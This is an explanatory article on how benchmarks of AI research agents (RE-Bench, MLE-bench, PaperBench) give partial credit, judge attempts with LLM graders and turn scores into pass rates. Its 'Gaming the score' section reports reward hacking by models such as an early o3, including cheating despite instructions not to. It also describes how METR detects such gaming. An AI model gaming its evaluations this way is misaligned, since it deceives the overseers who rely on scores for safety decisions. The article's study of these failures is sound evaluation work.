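# Partial credit and rubric scoring in benchmarks of AI agents that do machine learning research

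## Partial credit and what a score is asked to show

A research-agent benchmark is a set of tasks that tests whether an AI agent can do machine learning research without a person steering it. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running code and using tools. Each task comes with instructions, a computer to work on and a method for grading the files the agent leaves behind. One task may require a faster training script, another the most accurate classifier the agent can build, and another a fresh replication of a published paper's experiments. The benchmark's makers then combine the grades from all tasks into one headline number, which is what usually appears in leaderboards and announcements.

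RE-Bench (2024), MLE-bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025) are well-known benchmarks designed to give finer scores than right or wrong. Each gives partial credit, a score between failure and full success, for an incomplete or imperfect attempt. Each does this differently, and their scores do not all mean the same thing.

### Why pass/fail marking fits long tasks badly

Pass/fail marking works well when a task is short and has a clean outcome, such as a bug that is either fixed or not. Research tasks are long. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) estimate in *PaperBench* that human experts need at least several days to replicate a paper in their benchmark. Work of that length can go wrong in hundreds of places, and under pass/fail marking a single failure reduces the mark to zero. In an example from *Beyond pass@1* (2026), an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks and another that completes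 just one both score zero.

When nearly every attempt fails, pass/fail scoring gives many models a zero and hides progress from one model to the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of information in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. They ran 17 models on 46 long tasks, including reproducing experiments, games and software engineering. They split each task into subtasks with their own automatic checks and scored each run from 0 to 1 by taking a weighted average. Ten of the 17 models did not fully complete a single task. Of the 782 runs, only 50 (6.4%) reached 0.95, the level that Li and colleagues treat as a pass, and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 runs (62.8%) fell in between, and pass/fail scoring would have given them the same result as those 241. Of these 491 runs, 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95, nearly twice the number that passed.

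Not all of the runs in that middle group did useful work. Some of the checks cover only file formats and command-line behavior. These checks carry little weight, but a run that scores just above 0.05 may have passed little else. Partial credit also changes the ranking. The correlation between a model's pass rate and its average score was 0.74, so models with higher average scores do not always pass more often.

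An alternative to partial credit is to keep pass/fail marking and move the bar. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, tried this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with human scores. When the bar was the median human contestant's score, the ten best models released since the start of 2026 were statistically tied. When it was the contest winner's score, those ten split into two groups, but 89% of the models released earlier scored zero on every contest. Each bar separated only the agents whose ability lay near it. A graded score that could exceed the human reference separated the top models in both generations.

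The same analysis includes cases where partial credit adds nothing. On ALE-Bench, credit for results below the median human left the ten best models tied, because nearly all of them had already passed that point and their differences lay above it. On MLE-bench, a medal count already separated the top models, and a finer score blurred the differences because a few extreme values dominate many of the contest metrics. Partial credit below a threshold helps most when most attempts fall short of it, and differences above the threshold matter more as agents get stronger.

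### Three ways of giving partial credit

The first method is to rescale a metric. Many research tasks have a number to improve, such as a running time or an error rate, but numbers in such different units cannot be sensibly averaged together. RE-Bench therefore places each agent's result on a scale with two fixed points. The solution that the agent starts from scores 0, and a strong reference solution written by the benchmark's developers scores 1. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark about tuning the settings of training runs, uses a similar scale, on which an agent that makes things worse gets a negative score.

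*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compares agents with human competitors on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Each competition has its own metric, so raw scores are hard to combine. The benchmark instead uses the position the agent's submission would have had on the human leaderboard, and whether that position would earn a bronze, silver or gold medal. This is the coarsest of the three methods because the headline figure counts medals of any color, so each competition is effectively pass/fail, with a threshold based on human results.

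Replicating a paper doesn't produce a single number that can be rescaled or ranked. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues wrote a rubric for each of 20 papers, dividing the replications into a total of 8,316 small pass-or-fail criteria. An attempt's replication score is the weighted share of the paper's criteria that it meets. Some criteria check whether the attempt reproduced the paper's results, which is what replication means. Others check whether the agent wrote the right code and ran it. Starace and colleagues added these so that scores would improve incrementally, and an agent can therefore earn a good part of the credit without reproducing any of the results.

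A program can compute a running time or a leaderboard position, but deciding whether a few hundred lines of code correctly implement a method in a paper takes judgment. Starace and colleagues found that human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so they used an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an attempt meets each criterion. This saves expert time, but the accuracy of the score then depends on the accuracy of the judge.

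### What a score can mean

A reader might take an agent's score of 60% as a measure of how far the agent got through the task, how it compares with a person, or how much of its output a researcher could use.

Partial credit is most directly relevant to how far an agent got. But as *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out, the final score does not show where in a long run the agent made or lost progress.

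Comparing an agent with a person takes data from people who attempted the same task, and without it a score is easy to misread. On three of the PaperBench papers, the best of three attempts by people with PhD-level training in machine learning scored 41.4% on average after 48 hours. Although 41.4% would be a failing grade at school, it was well above the 26.6% that OpenAI's o1 model scored on the same papers. Even with human data, a comparison can mislead if the agent and the people worked under different conditions. On MLE-bench, o1-preview won an average of seven gold medals, more than the five Kaggle requires for its Grandmaster title. Chan and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, partly because the agent could use newer techniques than many of the human competitors had.

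Researchers sometimes deliberately discard partial credit to compare models with humans. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it half the time. They needed a pass or fail for every run, so they converted RE-Bench's continuous scores, setting the passing mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

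Whether a researcher could use the agent's draft depends on how much less time it takes to check and repair it than to do the work from scratch. None of these grading methods measures this time saving.

An invented example shows how much the three meanings can differ. A paper proposes adding a penalty term to the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, and reports that the penalty makes image classifiers more robust. An agent trying to replicate the paper writes the data loading, the network, the training loop, the evaluation and the plots, and everything runs. The code also computes and logs the penalty. But one misplaced call disconnects the penalty from the part of the program that updates the network, so it has no effect on training and all the results are for an ordinary classifier.

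Suppose the rubric has 100 equally weighted criteria and the agent's attempt meets 92 of them. Judged by the share of work completed, the replication is nearly done. If a graduate student reached 70 in the same time, the agent is also ahead of a capable person. But how useful the attempt is depends on how quickly a researcher finds the bug. One who finds it within an hour can fix it, rerun the experiments and save most of a week. If the search takes four days, starting from scratch might have been quicker, and a researcher who never finds the bug will report a false result about the paper. The score is 92 in all three cases. The student's attempt, with a correct loss function but no plotting scripts, could easily be the better one to build on despite its lower score.

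The grader may also miss the bug. The penalty is in the code and looks right, so a grader that reads the file could mark that criterion as met. That would raise the score to 93 and hide the most important error.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) report a similar real case in *ARE-bench*. Agents had to repair a failed training run in an ongoing research project, and two attempts got training running again, with a nonzero loss and parameters that updated. One attempt met all 20 checklist items. The other met 16, having changed the coordinate handling, labels and losses that the project's reference paper required. A grader that checked only whether training ran would have given both attempts full marks. Even with the detailed checklist, the repair that altered the research method scored 16 out of 20, which looks like a decent result.

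High scores should also be interpreted carefully. Lin and colleagues cite the 93.0% that Qwen reported for its Qwen3.8-Max model on PaperBench Code-Dev. In this lighter version of PaperBench, the judge only reads the code, and nobody runs it to check whether it reproduces the paper's results.

### Measuring the grader

To find out whether a judge can be trusted, researchers have human experts grade the same attempts and then compare the decisions one criterion at a time. There are four possible outcomes. Judge and expert may both pass the criterion or both fail it. The judge may pass something that the expert fails, which is a false pass, or fail something that the expert passes, which is a false fail. The usual measures are different ways of counting these outcomes:

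- Accuracy is the share of all criteria on which the judge and the expert agree.
- Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the expert also passes. False passes lower it.
- Recall is the share of the expert's passes that the judge also passes. False fails lower it.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

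Accuracy is the easiest of these to understand and also the easiest to be fooled by. If an attempt meets most of its criteria, a judge can agree with the expert most of the time just by passing nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement to expect by chance, p_e, given how often each grader passes things:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

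A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 criteria and agree on 90. If they assigned their passes at random, both would pass a given criterion with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa measures how far their actual agreement goes from chance toward perfect agreement, which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

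The table sets that case beside two others, all invented, in which the judge also agrees with the expert on 90 of 100 criteria.

| Case | Both pass | False passes | False fails | Both fail | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert each pass 90 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Judge passes all 100, expert passes 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
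| Judge and expert each pass 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The judge that passes everything has the highest F1 of the three, although it detects no errors, because F1 as defined above does not count correct fails. Some researchers compute a second F1 for the fails and average the two, which lowers the first judge's score to 0.72 and the second's to 0.47. An F1 figure therefore means little without knowing which version it is and what share of the criteria the experts passed.

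Kappa has its own weakness because it changes with the mix of passes and fails. The first and third judges each make five false passes and five false fails, but one has a kappa of 0.44 and the other 0.80. This makes it risky to compare kappas from two tests if the attempts were much better in one than in the other.

The first judge also gives the attempt 90%, the same score as the expert, because its five false passes and five false fails cancel out. That may be good enough for ranking agents, but not for a researcher who wants to know which parts of the code to trust, because the judge caught only five of the ten failures.

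### Who relies on the scores

Researchers use these scores to compare models and track progress. AI developers also use them when deciding what precautions a model needs. The PaperBench and MLE-bench papers both propose their benchmarks as measures for three safety frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The concern is that AI able to do machine learning research could lead to more capable AI faster than people can assess the risks.

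OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, which describes the model's safety testing, lists MLE-bench and PaperBench under "AI Self-Improvement". For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI used smaller versions of the two benchmarks, with 30 and 10 tasks respectively. Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold in this category until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) puts all three models in that family below High for self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also covers automated AI research.

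For a safety decision, the dangerous mistake is a score that is too low, either because the judge is too harsh or because the agent can do more than the scale measures. For a researcher who plans to build on an agent's code, false passes are the bigger risk.

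## RE-Bench and scores normalized against a reference solution

RE-Bench covers research engineering, the part of machine learning research that involves making a training script faster, repairing a damaged model or adjusting a method to get better results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2024 with seven open-ended tasks. In each task, the agent gets a starting solution and a limited amount of time to improve it. The grade comes from a scoring function, a program that measures the solution and returns a number. On most tasks, the agent can run this program while it works to see whether a change has helped.

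Kwa and colleagues list the tasks and their scoring functions:

| Task | What the agent must do | What the program measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a fine-tuning script without changing its behavior | Logarithm of the time to fine-tune on 1,000 data points |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast GPU code for a running total | Logarithm of the time taken on 100 billion random inputs |
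| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with scrambled word representations | log(loss − 1.5) on test text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller ones | Loss with the chosen settings, plus the error in the predicted loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without division, exponentiation and other standard operations | log(loss − 1.5) on test text |
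| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a chatbot | Win rate against two other versions of the model |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in the Rust language | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

Most of these directly measure how well something runs. In the chatbot task, however, another language model (Llama-3 8B) picks the winner of each comparison, so the score partly reflects that model's preferences.

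To compare agents with humans, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 people with professional machine learning experience. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes them as contacts of METR's staff, applicants for research jobs there and graduate students. They worked in nearly the same environment as the agents and could use AI assistants. METR wanted them to reach a good score within two hours and their best possible score by eight hours, and it acknowledges that these competing aims may have lowered both scores. After eight hours they averaged 0.64 on RE-Bench's normalized scale.

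### How the scale works

With the starting solution at 0 and the reference solution at 1, the formula is:

normalized score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

RE-Bench's two speed tasks use the logarithm of the running time, so the score depends on the factor by which an agent speeds up the script rather than the minutes it saves. Suppose a training script takes 60 minutes, the reference solution takes 15, and an agent gets the time down to 30. The agent has halved the runtime once and the reference halves it twice, so the agent scores 0.5. If the score were based on minutes, the agent would score 0.67, because it saved 30 of the 45 minutes that the reference saves.

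| Agent's runtime | Score using minutes | Score using logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | −0.44 | −0.21 |
| 60 minutes (start) | 0 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 15 minutes (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 minutes | 1.17 | 1.50 |

An agent that beats the reference scores above 1. The scale is logarithmic, so each halving of the running time adds 0.5 and the score has no upper limit. If the scale used minutes instead, a script that finished instantly would score 1.33.

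Scores above 1 now occur in practice. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the model cut the script's runtime in Optimize LLM Foundry from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution takes 94. That is a normalized score of 1.60 using the logarithm of the runtime, but it would be 1.23 using seconds. The card describes the result as double the human baseline, which matches the ratio of 94 seconds to 47.

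### What depends on the reference

A score of 1 is above the level of the average human expert, because METR had an expert spend much longer than eight hours on each reference solution. Experts given eight hours scored well below 1 on average, so an agent that scores 0.7 is ahead of the average expert attempt.

The score also depends on how good the reference and starting solutions are. In the invented example, the agent's 30-minute script scores 0.50 against a 15-minute reference. It would score 0.63 if the expert's script took 20 minutes, and 0.39 if the expert's script took 10. If the starting script were more wasteful and took 120 minutes, with the same 15-minute reference, the agent's script would score 0.67, because removing the extra waste would count as progress.

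A score of 0.5 on two tasks need not mean equal progress, because the formula measures the distance between two results, and the effort or insight needed to cover that distance can vary a lot. On a speed task, an agent might reach 0.5 in twenty minutes with one well-known fix but need weeks of low-level programming to reach 1. On the Rust task, getting to 0.5 might require the main idea behind the reference solution, after which the rest is routine.

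Even within a single task, equal improvements can earn different amounts of credit. On the two tasks scored by log(loss − 1.5), lowering the loss from 3.5 to 2.5 earns the same credit as lowering it from 2.5 to 2.0, because both halve the distance to 1.5. This may be sensible, since further gains usually get harder, but the benchmark's makers chose to value progress this way.

Ranking an agent's result among human results on the same task avoids some of these problems, because the order doesn't depend on which reference or units the makers choose. METR also reported its results this way, finding that DeepSeek-R1, given 16 hours per task, performed about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. But a rank depends on who took part, and if an agent beats everyone, its rank doesn't show by how much.

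### What an average assumes

Averaging normalized scores treats the distance from start to reference as equally valuable on every task. It also lets a very high score on one task make up for poor scores on others. An agent that scores 0.6 on each of five tasks averages 0.6, and so does one that scores 2.6 on one task and 0.1 on the other four, even though the second agent has barely improved on most of the starting solutions. A researcher with varied problems would probably prefer the first agent, while one who only needs faster training code might prefer the second.

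In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported an average score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. The average covers only five tasks, so a gain of 1.15 on one of them could account for the whole increase.

Google DeepMind uses five of the seven RE-Bench tasks, leaving out the chatbot and Rust tasks because they need internet access. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the agent has 32 hours for each task, split into 16 attempts of up to two hours, and its score is the best of the 16. To estimate that score, Google DeepMind runs the agent 24 times on each task, repeatedly samples 16 of those attempts and records the highest score in each sample.

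In Scaling Law Experiment, the agent can't see its score and so can't pick its best attempt. Google DeepMind therefore averages all the attempts. METR dropped the task from its early 2025 evaluations because models often did well through lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts. METR also used shorter attempts, taking the best of two 30-minute runs as a one-hour result, the best of four as a two-hour result, and so on. The two organizations' averages aren't directly comparable because they cover different tasks under different conditions.

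Taking the best of several attempts also changes the comparison with people. The human average of 0.64 comes from single eight-hour attempts. To estimate what people could do in 16 or 32 hours, METR took the best result from two or four different experts. One person who kept working for 32 hours might do better or worse.

### Turning the scale back into pass or fail

Kwa and colleagues use the term time horizon for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They estimated it by fitting this curve to the passes and failures on all their tasks:

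probability of passing = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. The method needs a human completion time for each task as well as the passes and failures.

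Most of the longer tasks Kwa and colleagues used come from HCAST, METR's broader set of software tasks. People working on HCAST tasks had a target to reach, so METR could time how long they took. On RE-Bench, the time was fixed at eight hours and the scores varied. The researchers therefore rated every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and set its passing mark at the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. The participants' access to AI assistants may have raised their scores, and therefore the passing marks.

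METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) had earlier used a single passing mark for every task, counting any score of 0.8 or more as a success. Experts averaged 0.64 on RE-Bench, so a typical expert result would have failed. Three weeks later, in its report on DeepSeek-R1, METR called such thresholds arbitrary and switched to a custom one for each task. If the passing mark is based on human scores, the choice of reference also doesn't affect whether an agent passes, because a better or worse reference would shift the agent's score and the passing mark together.

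Kwa and colleagues also tried keeping the continuous scores. They thought this captured more information from the RE-Bench tasks but overstated the time horizons of recent models, because averaging a score of 0.5 on a task is usually easier than matching human performance in half of attempts.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives each model's pass rate, using run logs that METR released. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passes in 3% of its attempts, GPT-5 in 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%. A passing mark can turn steady improvement in scores into a jump in the pass rate, so the rise from 62% to 97% between two successive Opus models may not reflect a breakthrough.

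Suppose the passing mark is 0.64 and a model's scores vary from one attempt to the next, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. Five successive models each improve their average score by the same amount:

| Model's average score | Attempts that pass | Change from previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3% | |
| 0.50 | 18% | +15 points |
| 0.65 | 53% | +35 points |
| 0.80 | 86% | +33 points |
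| 0.95 | 98% | +12 points |

The pass rate rises fastest when the average score is close to the mark, because a small improvement then lets many more attempts pass. As with the bars on ALE-Bench, the pass rate barely distinguishes between models that all score far below the mark, or between models that all score far above it. The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could reflect a modest improvement or a very large one, and only the continuous scores could show which. A pass rate of 97% also leaves almost no room to measure improvement in later models.

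Pass rates don't always rise with newer models. In Stanford AIMS Lab's data, GPT-5.3-Codex has a pass rate of 25%, lower than GPT-5's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores below the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a pass rate of 9%. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, so trouble on one or two makes a large difference. Results for the same model can also differ between sources. OpenAI's o3 passes 19% of the time in Stanford's data but 40% in the paper by Kwa and colleagues. One possible reason is a change in how METR counted attempts that cheated.

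The two kinds of score can differ widely for the same model. Gemini 3 Pro passes only 35% of the time in Stanford's data, yet it averages 1.04 in Google DeepMind's tests, which is above the reference. Much of the gap may come from taking the best of 16 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 35% chance of passing, at least one of 16 would pass 99.9% of the time. The true figure would be lower because some tasks are harder than others and the attempts are not fully independent. Still, a model that usually falls short of the average expert can score very well when only the best of many attempts counts.

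### Gaming the score

An agent may exploit a flaw in the scoring program or the task's setup instead of improving its solution, which METR calls reward hacking. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that an early version of o3 did this in 0.7% of its HCAST attempts and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which works out to roughly 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually did so in every attempt. These figures include reward hacking that failed to raise the score.

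METR suggests several possible reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which made flaws easier to find and may also have prompted the model to look for them. RE-Bench tasks are also harder, so an honest solution is less likely to succeed, and METR ran the two sets of tasks with different agent software. METR has not separated these effects. The first explanation poses a problem for the benchmark's design, because seeing how each change affects the score also lets an agent, or an honest researcher, make progress.

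Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added various instructions to the prompt for Optimize LLM Foundry and ran each version 20 times. Even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 gamed the score in 14 of 20 attempts. A small independent test, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found gaming in all ten attempts at this task. Clearer instructions didn't help there either, but an instruction that gave more context about the situation lowered the count to three in ten. Human experts had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had gamed a task similarly.

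Cheating distorts an average more when scores have no upper limit. In the invented example, if an agent tricks the timer into recording one second for the 60-minute script, it scores 5.9. If it honestly scores 0.5 on four other tasks, its average is 1.6, so it appears to beat the expert references even though its honest work got only halfway to them. Taking the best of many attempts makes this more likely. If 5% of attempts game the score, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 will, and that attempt will probably be the one that counts.

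METR looks for successful gaming and excludes it from the results it reports. RE-Bench's open-ended scale helps because an implausibly high score is a warning sign. On HCAST, where scores stop at 1, a gamed result can look the same as an honest success, so METR used a language model to flag suspicious attempts and then reviewed them by hand. Neither method caught every case when METR tried both on RE-Bench attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the five cases of gaming that the two methods found together, looking for unusually high scores found three and the language model found four.

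In the Restricted Architecture MLM task, models often use operations that the instructions forbid, and the scoring program doesn't always detect them. The resulting solutions can score very high, even though they are useless to anyone who needs a model that obeys the restriction. METR left the task out of its gaming figures because it couldn't tell whether the models were deliberately breaking the rule or had forgotten it.

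By 2026, METR's conclusions about a model could depend on how it counted cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its wider set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its standard practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When METR excluded these attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval (13 to 11,400 hours) because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

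### What a researcher gets from a high score

If the score is legitimate, the researcher gets something that works, because a program has run the solution and measured it. A grader reading the code could have missed the bug in the earlier example of the disconnected penalty term, but on RE-Bench a change that doesn't affect the result doesn't change the score. A real reduction from 300 seconds to 47 could be worth having, even if the code is ugly, for a training script that someone will run hundreds of times.

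The time the agent has saved is harder to estimate. The scoring functions don't measure whether the code is understandable to a person, has tests or would fit into a larger project. METR has studied these questions separately by having people review agents' code. A researcher also has to rule out gaming, which METR notes can require knowing the task well and reading the code carefully. The highest scores need the most careful checking because they are the most likely to be false.

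The score also doesn't show whether the gain carries over to other settings. A script tuned for one GPU may be slower on another, and a trick that lowers the loss of a small model may not help a large one. Choosing the best of many attempts can also exaggerate the gain. Suppose an agent produces 16 equally fast scripts and random variation shifts each measured time by about 5%. The script with the best time will look about 9% faster than it is, and it will usually be slower when rerun.

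The tasks leave out much of what makes research difficult. Kwa and colleagues point out that automatic scoring limits the form a solution can take and reduces the need for value judgments. They checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals and mistakes that are hard to undo. The tasks had 3.2 of these features on average, and none had more than eight. They estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. RE-Bench gives the agent a problem and a metric to improve, while researchers often spend much of a project working out both.

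Google DeepMind is similarly cautious about its own results. One of the capability levels it watches for is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score was well above the human-written references, but Google DeepMind placed the model below the alert threshold for that level. In its earlier safety report, the company explained that RE-Bench covers only a narrow subset of what AI researchers do. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model can't do much to speed up AI research, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can.

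## MLE-bench and medal thresholds from Kaggle leaderboards

MLE-bench compares an agent with the people who competed on the same problem, whereas RE-Bench's scale depends on a reference solution that an expert wrote for each task. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions and excluded those run by Kaggle's users, which left 586. They screened these by hand and chose 75 with problems relevant to modern machine learning and metrics they could compute themselves. The 75 competitions had together offered almost $2 million in prizes, and their problems include classifying photographs, predicting taxi fares and deciphering ancient scrolls.

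MLE-bench rates 22 of its competitions as Low complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding training time. Another 38 are Medium (two to ten hours) and 15 are High (more than ten). The 22 Low competitions also form MLE-bench Lite, a cheaper version of the benchmark.

### From predictions to a medal

Contestants in a Kaggle competition get a training set with the correct answers and a test set without them, and submit predictions for the test set. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after the competition ends, so for most competitions Chan and colleagues built a new test set by holding back part of the public training data, usually 10%.

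The agent reads the competition's description, trains its models and writes its predictions to a file. In the standard setup it has 24 hours and one Nvidia A10 GPU. It can check that the file is in the right format but, unlike a Kaggle contestant, it never sees a score. A local program compares the predictions with the held-back answers and finds where the result would have placed on an archived copy of the competition's private leaderboard. MLE-bench uses the private leaderboard because some contestants overfit to the public one, which they can see during the competition.

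The position needed for a medal depends on how many teams entered:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

With 2,000 teams, 0.2% is four teams, so an agent needs rank 14 or better for gold, 100 for silver and 200 for bronze.

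The share of teams an agent must beat to win a medal varies a lot between competitions, although Kaggle's rules are meant to make a medal reflect a similar achievement regardless of competition size. Bronze requires finishing in the top 40% of a small competition but the top 10% of a large one. Gold goes to the top 5 of 50 teams (10%), but to the top 19 of 4,539 (0.4%).

### What the headline number ignores

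MLE-bench's main metric is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. Chan and colleagues meant this to be a hard target, and they note that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. Because each attempt is scored pass/fail, a result below bronze gets no credit, and silver or gold gets no more credit than bronze.

In Random Acts of Pizza, contestants predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded. The metric is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. *MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists the medal thresholds as 0.692 for bronze, 0.765 for silver and 0.979 for gold. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gives the same bronze and gold thresholds but a lower silver threshold of 0.724, and reports a median human score of 0.599.

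Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The FM Agent*, list the scores of six agents on this task. The table applies Fang and colleagues' thresholds to them:

| Agent | Score | Medal at that score | Credit in the headline number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master | 0.652 | None | 0 |
| InternAgent | 0.677 | None | 0 |
| Operand ensemble | 0.701 | Bronze | 1 |
| FM Agent (average of three runs) | 0.759 | Bronze | 1 |
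| Neo | 0.792 | Silver | 1 |
| R&D-Agent | 0.796 | Silver | 1 |

InternAgent and the Operand ensemble differ by only 0.024, but one gets full credit and the other gets none. The Operand ensemble and R&D-Agent get the same credit, although the gap between them is four times as large.

In the aerial cactus competition, which involves spotting cacti in aerial photographs, every medal requires a perfect score of 1.0. With 1,221 teams, the bronze cutoff falls at rank 122, and 150 teams tied at 1.0. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLE-World* that a score of 0.99996 beats 87.7% of the teams but earns no medal.

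### Percentiles instead of medals

Ko and colleagues argue for using percentiles, the share of human teams that a submission beats. They had trained a small model to predict a machine learning program's output without running it. To test whether these predictions helped an agent find better solutions, they ran six versions of the agent three times each on 17 of the Low competitions, producing 306 submissions.

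Nine of the 17 competitions never yielded a medal, so the medal rate did not reflect any improvement on them. Twelve never yielded a gold. Seventeen of the 31 golds came from one competition, on detecting insults in online comments, which had only 50 teams.

The choice of measure also changed which version of the agent looked best. The table compares the standard agent with a version called Fusion, which combines ideas from several candidate programs:

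| Measure | Standard agent | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions | 78.4% | 96.1% |
| Any medal | 11 of 51 | 11 of 51 |
| Gold medals | 6 of 51 | 3 of 51 |
| Average percentile | 36.9 | 47.2 |

Fusion and the standard agent are tied on medals, and the standard agent has twice as many golds, but Fusion fails less often and usually places higher. The difference in golds is only three runs, which could easily be luck. Ko and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Hambardzumyan and colleagues ranked agents by percentile for similar reasons: medal thresholds amplify noise and hide progress on hard tasks.

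Percentiles have problems too. When many teams have nearly the same score, a small improvement can move an agent past a large share of them. Ko and colleagues found that in a competition on converting written English to its spoken form, an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th. Averaging percentiles also gives little weight to top results. In a large competition, moving from the 90th percentile to the 99th can turn a bronze into a gold, but it adds no more to the average than moving from the 40th to the 49th.

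Like other forms of partial credit, percentiles help most when most attempts fall short of the threshold, as they did for Ko and colleagues, who used a fairly small model to write the code. For an agent that wins medals in most competitions, the differences that matter are near the top of the leaderboard, where percentiles differ little. *MLEvolve* (2026) reports both medal rates and the average share of human competitors beaten.

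A normalized score like RE-Bench's is another option. Chan and colleagues used one when testing for memorization, with the competition's sample submission at 0 and the gold threshold at 1. If random guessing scores 0 on the pizza task, the median human scores 0.21, and the bronze and silver thresholds are 0.40 and 0.55.

### The 2024 results and repeated attempts

In the original tests, the best system, OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts. It ran inside AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions. A scaffold is the software that prompts a model, runs its code and keeps track of what it has tried. GPT-4o's results varied greatly with the scaffold. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB.

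More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold. It beat the median human in 29.4% of attempts. In 12.5% of all attempts, it beat the median but won no medal, and these count the same in the headline score as the 17.2% that produced no valid submission.

Repeated attempts raised the rate considerably. When o1-preview had eight tries at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of them. Chan and colleagues estimated this with a measure called pass@k. If an agent makes n attempts at a competition and c of them earn a medal, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one medal is:

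pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If two of 16 attempts at a competition earn a medal, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 77%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all competitions.

If every attempt at every competition had an independent 16.9% chance of a medal, eight attempts would win at least one medal about 77% of the time. The actual figure was less than half that because o1-preview's medals were concentrated in certain competitions, and extra attempts help only where the agent can succeed occasionally.

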